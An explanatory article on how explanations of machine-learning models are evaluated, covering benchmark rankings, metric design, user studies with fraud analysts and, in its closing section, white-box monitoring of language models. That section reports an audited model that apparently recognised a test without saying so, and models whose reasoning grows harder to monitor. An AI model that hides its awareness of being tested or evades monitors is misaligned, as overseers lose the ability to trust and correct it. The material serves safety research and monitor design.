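In-situ metrics also depend on ex-situ evidence. A deletion score does not come with an error rate. To find out how often a metric approves a false explanation, we have to run it on explanations known to be false, which usually means building a model whose workings are known. The AXE experiments used ten deceptive models for this. If the results of such experiments did not carry over to deployments at all, we would not know how far to trust an in-situ score there either.

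### How much a local check can tell the bank

An invented example shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose 80% of a method's explanations were faithful on a known-answer benchmark, with each explanation counted as either faithful or unfaithful. The bank then runs a local check on the explanation for one applicant, perhaps a perturbation test with a pass mark. The check passes 90% of faithful explanations and 30% of unfaithful ones.

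Out of 1,000 explanations, 800 are faithful and 720 of those pass. The other 200 are unfaithful and 60 of those pass. The chance that an explanation that passed is faithful is therefore

720 / (720 + 60) = 0.92.

Now suppose the benchmark rate does not carry over, perhaps because the bank's data contain many duplicate columns, and only half of the explanations are faithful. Then 450 faithful and 150 unfaithful explanations pass, and the chance is

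450 / (450 + 150) = 0.75.

| Share of explanations that are faithful | Chance of being faithful after a pass | Chance of being faithful after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 36% |
| 50% | 75% | 13% |

A bank that relied on the benchmark rate would think that one in 13 of the explanations that passed was wrong, when one in four was. The local check is useful in both cases, but the starting rate still matters.

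The bank can partly correct the starting rate from its own results, because

share that passes = 0.3 + 0.6 · (share that is faithful).

If 80% of its explanations were faithful, 78% should pass. If only 60% of a few hundred explanations pass, the bank can infer that about half are faithful.

This correction assumes that the check's error rates carry over. Suppose the check passes 60% of unfaithful explanations at this bank instead of 30%. This could easily happen with duplicate columns, since any check that always keeps x1 and x2 equal will pass explanation B. If 80% of the explanations are faithful, 84% will now pass, and the bank will wrongly infer that 90% are faithful. A pass will also be weaker evidence, raising the chance that an explanation is faithful from 80% to only 86%.

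### Do rankings of methods carry over?

Most studies compare rankings of methods, not rates like the 80% in the example. Comparing rankings is a weaker test, because a method could be right 80% of the time on a benchmark and 50% of the time at the bank and still be the best one available. The studies also mainly use in-situ metrics on research models, so they show whether results from one model apply to another, which matters to anyone who reads a published score.

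Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) report the most discouraging results in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They introduced Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares eight attribution methods in 26 settings. The settings combine six image networks, four image datasets and two orders of removing pixels (most or least important first). For nine pairings of network and dataset, they changed one element at a time and counted how often the old and new rankings of the methods had a correlation above 0.8.

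| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The collection of pictures | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Guided backpropagation did very well on ImageNet photographs but ranked third from last on pictures of food, with the same type of network. Even with ROAD, which fills in removed pixels more realistically, none of the rankings from the four settings tested were strongly correlated.

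The threshold of 0.8 is strict. If two rankings of eight methods differ only because one method moves from first place to fifth, their correlation is 0.76, which would not count as strong. Some of the rankings that fell below the threshold may therefore have put most of the methods in the same order.

Rankings were much steadier within a single training run. For a network learning to classify satellite images, the rankings were almost the same after 100, 150 and 200 passes through the training data. So a bank that tests explanations of its own model can probably keep using the results as that model trains further. The experiment does not cover a new model trained from scratch.

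Klein, Lüth and colleagues are more optimistic in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations. It uses ordinary pictures, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points that trace an object's shape), with three datasets and three types of network for each kind of data.

Rankings of explanation methods usually carried over between datasets and networks if the kind of data stayed the same, but the ranks of Grad-CAM and its relatives varied between networks. LRP also performed differently on transformers than on older image networks. Many rankings changed when the kind of data changed. For example, LIME's median rank for fidelity was 16th of 17 methods on images but 6th of 14 on point clouds.

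The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to. Duan and colleagues ranked methods by one measure in each setting, whereas Klein and colleagues looked at trends across many metrics, which reduces the influence of any one metric's quirks. But metrics can disagree a lot even when their average is steady. For four of the methods, including DeepLIFT (which compares a network's activity with its activity on a baseline), the image metrics agreed with each other significantly more than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases.

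Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. They report that it was consistently among the best methods for fidelity and robustness. In their point cloud results, however, seven of the 14 methods tested had a better mean rank for fidelity than Expected Gradients.

A later study allows a rough check of this recommendation on a medical task. In *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026) trained a network on three-dimensional scans to predict how long patients would live without their cancer returning. They then ranked 13 explanation methods on 163 test patients, using an approach modelled on LATEC. The mean ranks for fidelity are shown below, where lower is better. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, weights the network's internal maps by their effect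 on the output.

| Method | LATEC, three-dimensional scans (17 methods) | Cancer study (13 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Score-CAM | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| Middle rank | 9 | 7 |

Expected Gradients went from better than average to slightly worse than average. Score-CAM came first, although Klein and colleagues had advised against its family of methods for three-dimensional scans. But Expected Gradients ranked best for robustness in the cancer study, so that part of the recommendation carried over.

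The result comes from one network and one dataset, and the fidelity metrics disagreed so much that the standard deviation of each method's ranks was between 3.5 and 5. This evidence is too weak to conclude that Score-CAM is the best choice for such scans. A hospital could reasonably use LATEC to choose a few methods to try, but it would still need to try them.

The ranking changes again for documents. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on models that read scanned forms, receipts and other documents. Occlusion, which covers one part of the input at a time and records the change in the output, did best overall. Multiplying each input value by its gradient was among the worst methods on most metrics, though it came first in Duan and colleagues' overall ranking for pictures.

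Many of the differences between methods in the document study were not statistically significant. The evaluation may also have favoured occlusion, because it and most of the fidelity metrics replaced parts of the document with the same neutral values.

Saifullah and colleagues also found that two of their 17 metrics were useless for these models. One was a version of infidelity that adds random noise to the input. It gave nearly the same score to every method except two based on attention weights. Another version of infidelity easily distinguished A from B for the lender's model, so a metric that works well in one setting may fail in another, as with the bank's local check.

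Studies of other kinds of data and models also found that no single method was always best. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports that no attribution method was best on tabular data under all the conditions it tested, and warns against choosing one by reputation. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compared methods for finding which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's answer, and found that their rankings depended on both the prompt and what the model had already learned in training.

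*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) tested methods on pictures of skin lesions and found that changing only the threshold at which a pixel counted as highlighted produced contradictory rankings. Performance also varied substantially with lesion size, so an average over all sizes could mislead a clinic that mostly sees small lesions. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) had already concluded that developers should measure methods on their own use case instead of relying on general benchmarks.

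There is less evidence on whether ex-situ and in-situ tests agree. Retraining and ROAD ranked methods similarly in experiments by Rong and colleagues, but both tests used the same pictures. For a bank, a more useful experiment would be to take the method that did best on a retraining test or known-answer benchmark and check its explanations of an unrelated model in use.

### When a hospital switches explanation methods

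Some published results rank models, rather than explanation methods, by how stable their explanations are. These results may not carry over to a hospital that uses the same model with a different explanation method. Elangovan and Ting tested this with three networks that classify chest X-rays in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026).

They trained each network in two phases, keeping most of it fixed in the first and letting more of its layers change in the second. They then compared heatmaps from the two phases for the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks had classified correctly both times. They measured overlap as the area highlighted in both heatmaps divided by the area highlighted in at least one.

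They did this with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each location in a network's internal maps separately, while Grad-CAM++ gives each map a single weight.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 had the most stable ones with Grad-CAM++. A hospital that chose InceptionV3 because of the LayerCAM result would therefore have the less stable of the two models if its software displayed Grad-CAM++ heatmaps. For X-rays showing COVID-19, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

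Only the top two networks changed places, and ResNet50V2 was last both times, though Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. The study also measures stability, not fidelity. A heatmap that changes during training may be correct before and after the change, because the network has changed too.

Elangovan and Ting argue that there is no accepted way to choose the right explanation method for a network, so a hospital can't just choose one and ignore how its model would look under another. They do accept stability claims that are explicitly limited to one method. A hospital that always uses LayerCAM can therefore use the LayerCAM column, as long as it doesn't describe the network's explanations as stable in general.

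### Why no method can be best everywhere

Some of this instability is unavoidable. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients, all fit a simple model g, usually a linear one, to the complicated model f near the input. The methods differ in how they measure the error of the fit and in which altered inputs they consider (their neighbourhood).

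Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all possible inputs:

d = min over g of [max over x of error(f, g, x)].

The researchers proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits f in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least d. The proof follows from the definition of d, which implies that every simple model, including the one that serves as the explanation, is wrong by at least d on some input. In any neighbourhood that contains that input, the explanation's worst error is therefore at least d.

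Suppose a lender's model gives 4 points per unit of income up to one unit, and no more after that. For an applicant with an income of 0.5, the explanation "4 points per unit" is right, including for small changes in income. For an income of 2, it predicts 8 points, but the model gives 4. The best straight line for incomes from 0 to 2 is 1 + 2·income, which is wrong by 1 point at incomes of 0, 1 and 2. So d is 1, and every linear explanation of this model is wrong by at least 1 point somewhere in that range.

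The theorem rules nothing out when f is itself simple. The lender's usual model, 4·x1 + x3, is linear, so d is 0 and a single linear explanation fits it everywhere. Han and colleagues therefore suggest choosing methods that recover the model exactly whenever it is simple enough to allow this.

In one of their experiments, they explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries. They altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest, which should have changed the prediction little. When they set these features to zero, LIME, SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. The ranking of methods therefore depended on the neighbourhood the evaluators chose, meaning how they altered the features. Picard and colleagues later found the same with image networks.

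The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but that neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody cares about, so one method could still be the best for every question lenders ask. The theorem also concerns different neighbourhoods of a single model, so it applies to in-situ tests as much as to ex-situ ones. A bank that runs a perturbation test on its own model will favour methods whose neighbourhood resembles the test's. To be useful to the bank, a benchmark should at least make the kind of change the bank wants to know about.

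### Results that hold for a whole class of models

A mathematical proof can carry over to a deployment without anyone testing the bank's explanations, as long as the bank's model meets the proof's conditions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove results of this kind in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They ask what a recipient learns from a correct explanation beyond the prediction itself. They start with all the models that the recipient considers possible and that give the known prediction, then discard those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of decisions on other cases than the starting set did.

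Suppose an applicant scores 5, the threshold is 3, and the explanation is that the score rises by 4 points per unit of income at the applicant's present income. If the model could be any smooth curve, the applicant can't infer anything from this about what would happen with one more unit of income, because the curve could turn downwards immediately.

Now suppose the lender also guarantees that the slope is always between −4 and 4 and changes by at most 2 per unit of income. Without the explanation, one more unit could still lower the score to 5 − 4 = 1, a refusal. With it, the slope after one more unit is at least 2, so the score is at least

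5 + (4 + 2)/2 = 8,

and the lender would certainly approve the application.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable models in general but informative when slopes and curvature are low. They also prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. The proofs assume that explanations are computed correctly, so they do not show whether the explanation a bank gives an applicant is faithful. But the bank can learn something about how informative its SHAP explanations can be to applicants from the depth of its decision trees alone.

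## How should explanations be judged in a running system?

A bank that has used benchmarks to narrow its choice of explanation methods still has to find out how well they explain its own model. Dembinsky and colleagues offer practical advice for this situation, although they call comprehensive guidelines for choosing metrics an open research topic.

### Choosing the metrics

Some of the researchers they cite would start by comparing the bank's model with a readable one trained on the same data. If the two predict about equally well, the bank can switch and read its reasons directly from the coefficients or rules. A bank that keeps its opaque model can proceed as follows:

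1. Name the type of explanation that people will receive. Of the 41 groups of metrics, 25 apply to feature attributions, but the review found published uses of only 2 for written justifications.
2. Choose the qualities that matter most for the purpose.
3. Use benchmark results, including ex-situ ones, to shortlist a few methods.
4. Run several in-situ metrics on the shortlisted methods, using the bank's own model and a sample of real applications. Try each metric with more than one reasonable setting.
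5. Score random explanations in the same way, for instance by shuffling the attributions.

Shortlisting methods from benchmarks goes beyond the review's advice, which leaves ex-situ metrics mainly to researchers and rarely recommends level V for a fixed application. But a benchmark doesn't have to be very reliable to be useful for shortlisting. If it is wrong about a method, the bank either overlooks a good candidate or tests a bad one, and the bank's own tests may well expose the bad one.

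The bank needs random explanations as a baseline because few metrics have a threshold for a good score. Nobody can say whether a deletion area of 1.17 is good in general, but it is usually clear whether higher or lower is better, so the bank can at least check that a method does better than chance.

Metrics often give conflicting results. Some researchers combine them into one number, for example with a weighted sum, but there is no accepted way to do this. A combined score can also hide a serious fault, because an unfaithful explanation may still score well if it is short. The bank should keep the scores separate and decide in advance which quality takes priority.

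### Which qualities matter to whom?

For cases of doubt, Dembinsky and colleagues recommend fidelity as the most critical quality for trustworthiness and parsimony as often the most practical one for making explanations accessible. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience what they would want from explanations for different purposes. Participants rated 12 qualities from 1 to 5. Some of the average ratings for three of the purposes are below.

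| Quality | Making decisions with the model's help | Assessing what the model can do | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 4.22 | 4.10 | 4.66 |
| Openness about the explanation's limits | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 3.34 | 3.45 | 4.28 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.07 | 4.24 | 3.60 |
| Brevity | 3.09 | 3.58 | 2.84 |

A bank may therefore need different metrics for its loan officers and its auditors, even if both see explanations of the same model. An auditor wants every factor the model used, while an officer deciding on one application can do without some of them.

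Brevity ranked near the bottom overall, which seems to conflict with the advice about parsimony. Liao and colleagues suggest that ease of understanding may be a better target, since a short explanation can still be hard to follow. Openness about limits ranked second, but it is not among the seven qualities in the review, so a bank that cares about it will find few metrics for measuring it.

The ratings are a rough guide because the sample was small and the participants' opinions about imagined tasks may differ from what would help them in practice.

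### When is a score good?

An explanation's raw score is hard to interpret because the possible scores differ from one prediction to the next. The lender's model, 4·x1 + x3, outputs 5 for the applicant (1, 1, 1) and 15 for the applicant (3, 3, 3). Three features can be ranked in only six ways, so we can calculate the insertion area for every ranking. Larger areas are better, and the two explanations below have the same area.

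| Applicant | Ranking in the explanation | Insertion area | Place among the six rankings | Area for the reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | x1, x2, x3 | 3.50 | Second best | 1.50 |
| (3, 3, 3) | x2, x3, x1 | 3.50 | Worst | 11.50 |

With ten features there are over three million rankings, so an evaluator can't normally score them all. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose a shortcut called the Quality Gap Estimate (QGE):

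1. Score the explanation with any metric for which higher is better.
2. Reverse the explanation. The feature with the largest attribution gets the smallest one, the feature with the second largest gets the second smallest, and so on.
3. Score the reversed explanation and subtract:

QGE = score of the explanation − score of the reversed explanation.

A positive result suggests that the explanation is better than average for this prediction, and a negative result suggests that it is worse. In the table, QGE is 2 for the first applicant's explanation and −8 for the second's. The sizes of these values are not comparable between applicants, because the second applicant's score can fall further.

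Reversing the feature ranking in the true explanation A, (4, 0, 1), happens to give the false explanation B, (0, 4, 1). With the insertion area as the metric, QGE is 2.67 for A and −2.67 for B. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives the same values. The two calculations are equivalent because removing features from the top of a ranking produces the same altered inputs as restoring them from the bottom.

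Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested QGE on two small datasets by scoring every possible ranking of the features for five records from each. For the Avila manuscript data, which has ten features, QGE put 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the raw score did. The usual alternative, subtracting the average score of some random explanations, needed more than six random explanations to do as well, while QGE needs only one extra score.

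The advantage over a single random explanation was smaller in some other settings. On ImageNet photographs, the rank correlation with the raw score rose by 0.11 to 0.15 when the explanations ranked blocks of pixels, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 when they ranked single pixels. QGE brought almost no benefit for the Faithfulness Correlation metric, probably because that metric's scores vary a lot between runs.

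The researchers also checked whether metrics stay steady under small disturbances and react to large ones. On small images of clothing, a pixel-removal test scored 0.80 out of 1 with QGE and 0.58 with a random explanation. Scores hardly changed for two metrics that compare heatmaps with a marked region.

QGE does not correct a metric that measures the wrong thing. AXE gives A and B the same score because the two income columns are identical. Since B is the reverse of A, QGE based on AXE is 0 for both, which wrongly suggests that each is average. The raw score is better for comparing two explanations of the same prediction, because QGE sometimes changes their order. QGE is more useful to a bank that has one explanation per applicant and wants to find the poor explanations.

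### Metrics that a method has already optimised

A method that searches for the nearest counterfactual will naturally do well on distance metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure may stop being a good measure when it becomes a target.

One variant of the lender's model subtracts 6 points for each unit by which x1 exceeds x2, a penalty that no real applicant incurs. If a program tries all six rankings for the applicant (1, 1, 1) and keeps the one with the smallest deletion area, it will choose B's ranking, with an area of −0.17, because removing x2 alone triggers the penalty. If the bank then runs a deletion test, the result will look excellent. Comparing B's ranking with random explanations won't reveal that its score depends on the penalty either, because it does beat them on this test.

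Choosing among methods is a milder form of optimisation. If a bank tries ten methods with several settings each and keeps the one with the best deletion score, that score is probably partly due to luck. Testing the chosen method on applications that weren't used to choose it removes this advantage. It would not help with the lender's variant, where the penalty affects the test for every applicant. There the bank needs a metric with different assumptions, such as one that changes both income columns together. This metric would not favour B, although it could not distinguish A from B either.

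### What should designers of metrics disclose?

A bank can only choose metrics with different assumptions if their designers state them. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* examined eleven surveys of the field and found that papers often introduce a metric without declaring which quality it targets or under what conditions its results hold. It proposes that every paper with a new metric include a card in four parts:

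- identity: the metric's name, the qualities it targets, and whether it involves no people, lay people or real users;
- scope: the kinds of model, data and explanation it suits, and all its assumptions;
- validation: available code, evidence that the metric works, ways to game it, and known failures;
- relationships: similar metrics, what to do when they disagree, and when not to use this one.

The most unusual field is for gaming, where designers have to describe how a method could score well without improving the quality the metric targets. The paper includes a completed card for the deletion test, with entries such as these.

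| Field | Entry for the deletion test |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The replacement for missing features is meaningful and does not itself break the model |
| Gaming risk | A method could select features whose removal makes the input look unnatural |
| Known failure | The model may fall back on a correlated feature that is still present |
| Disagreement with insertion | Prefer deletion when the aim is to find features that the model needs |

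A bank with duplicate columns would learn from this card that the deletion test may mislead it. But the example describes a high deletion score as a success, although a small area under the deletion curve is the good result. The template has no field for which direction is better or which model the conclusion is about. The bank would want to know the model too, since a retraining test and a deletion test may both be described as measuring fidelity.

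The proposal recommends starting at workshops and adding the cards to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already use. Language models could fill in the factual fields, while researchers would judge matters such as the risk of gaming. The proposal offers no evidence yet that cards lead to better evaluations, and designers may not know how their metrics fail or may not want to disclose it.

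### An experiment with fraud analysts

Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to give them to people who do the work. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts at an online merchant.

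The merchant's model gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. In general, the system approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts review the rest. For the experiment, the analysts reviewed past orders and could approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. The experiment had seven conditions with 500 orders each. In one, the analysts saw only the details of the order, and in another they also saw the risk score. Three more added the six most important features according to LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees) or TreeInterpreter (another method for trees).

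The last two conditions were placebos. One showed randomly chosen features as if they were the explanation, and the other showed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the order's time stamp.

The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the merchant lost through wrong decisions. The researchers assumed that a good customer's future business is worth three times the present order, so approving a legitimate order is worth four times its value. Declining one loses the sale half the time and the customer a tenth of the time, which costs 0.5 + 0.1·3 = 0.8 times its value. Approving a fraud costs three times its value. This gives

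share lost = (0.8·D + 3·F) / (4·L),

where D is the value of legitimate orders declined, F the value of frauds approved, and L the value of all legitimate orders.

Suppose an analyst reviews ten orders of $100, of which two are fraudulent. Declining one legitimate order costs 80/3,200, or 2.5% of the possible revenue. Approving one fraudulent order costs 300/3,200, or 9.4%. Either mistake alone leaves the analyst's accuracy at 90%, so accuracy does not reflect the difference in the merchant's losses.

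The researchers also measured decision time, with a penalty of ten minutes for each order that an analyst passed on. These are the results.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% |
| The same, with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% |
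| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% |
| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% |
| The same, with irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% |

The risk score made the analysts almost 30 seconds faster. Adding explanations did not significantly change the revenue lost, the accuracy or the number of orders passed on, but TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds. The real explanations did not lead to better decisions than the placebos.

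Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the risk score alone. If the merchant had asked them only whether the explanations helped, it might have concluded that they did.

### Why an earlier study disagreed

Jesus and colleagues (2021) had tested the same three methods with the same analysts and merchant, and reported that explanations significantly improved accuracy. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, that study simplified the task. Half of the orders were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality. The analysts could not pass on a doubtful order, and the researchers ignored an order's value when measuring accuracy. The study also had no placebo conditions and used fewer orders per condition.

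Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the more favourable result to such simplifications. They changed all of them at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. The new measure can't be the whole reason, because explanations also failed to improve accuracy in the later study. The choice of measure did matter for the risk score, which raised accuracy by almost 6 percentage points without clearly reducing the revenue lost.

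The later study also has weaknesses. It had only three analysts, although they were all the analysts who did this work. They saw the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore unhelpful information. Finding no significant benefit also does not prove that there is none.

The researchers did not measure fidelity, so the explanations may have been faithful but useless. In interviews, the analysts asked for context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and for an interface that would direct them to the relevant information. A list of six features provided neither, even if it was accurate.

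### Designing a trial

Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, where researchers drew up reusable designs for such experiments. They recommend checking an explanation's fidelity and stability before testing it on users. This order makes sense because a convincing but false explanation can do well in a user study. A bank that ran the trial first might choose an explanation such as B because its loan officers liked it.

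The seminar's participants also separate what people report from what they do. A user who claims to understand a model should be able to predict its output for new cases. Likewise, trust is an attitude researchers can ask about, while reliance is behaviour they can observe.

In one of their designs, a nurse has one free intensive care bed and several patients who may need it. The nurse first chooses a patient without help and then sees a model's ranking, which is right in 80% of cases. Some nurses also see an explanation of the ranking. The researchers would record how often the nurses choose the right patient, follow good advice, and are misled by bad advice. A useful explanation should help them tell good advice from bad.

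The comparison with nurses who see only the ranking is essential. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an earlier study in which five anaesthetists detected the risk of low blood oxygen better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. That study had no condition with the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Including nurses who see only the ranking avoids this mistake, but adding a placebo condition could still help, because any extra information might make people think longer about a decision.

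The right comparison depends on the purpose. If developers use explanations to improve a model, the seminar's report suggests comparing how much they improve it with and without explanations. For an audit, it prioritizes fidelity, stability, coverage and the auditor's actual understanding, and treats reliance as irrelevant. The report contains no results from carrying out these proposals.

### Monitoring language models

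Explanations can also help a company monitor its own language models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

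According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's internal activity instead of relying on what the model writes.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. It consists of two copies of the language model under study:

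1. One copy receives an activation, a list of numbers that records the model's internal state at one point, and writes a description of it.
2. The other copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

An accurate reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation. But the pair was trained on this score, so the score is a poor independent check on whether the description is true in the ordinary sense of its words. In principle, the two copies could come to use a phrase as a code for something else. The researchers acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, although in their tests the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

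They therefore looked for other evidence. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test without saying so. The researchers checked these findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. This gave them in-situ evidence about the audited model. They also ran an ex-situ test, in which AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

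A monitor based on such descriptions could be useful without being reliable enough to use alone. Suppose the model seriously misbehaves in 100 out of a million conversations, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 1% of the others. It flags 90 bad conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Staff still benefit, because they have to investigate about 10,000 conversations instead of a million. But they have to confirm each flag by other means, however convincing the description is, and they need another safeguard to catch the 10 bad conversations the monitor missed.
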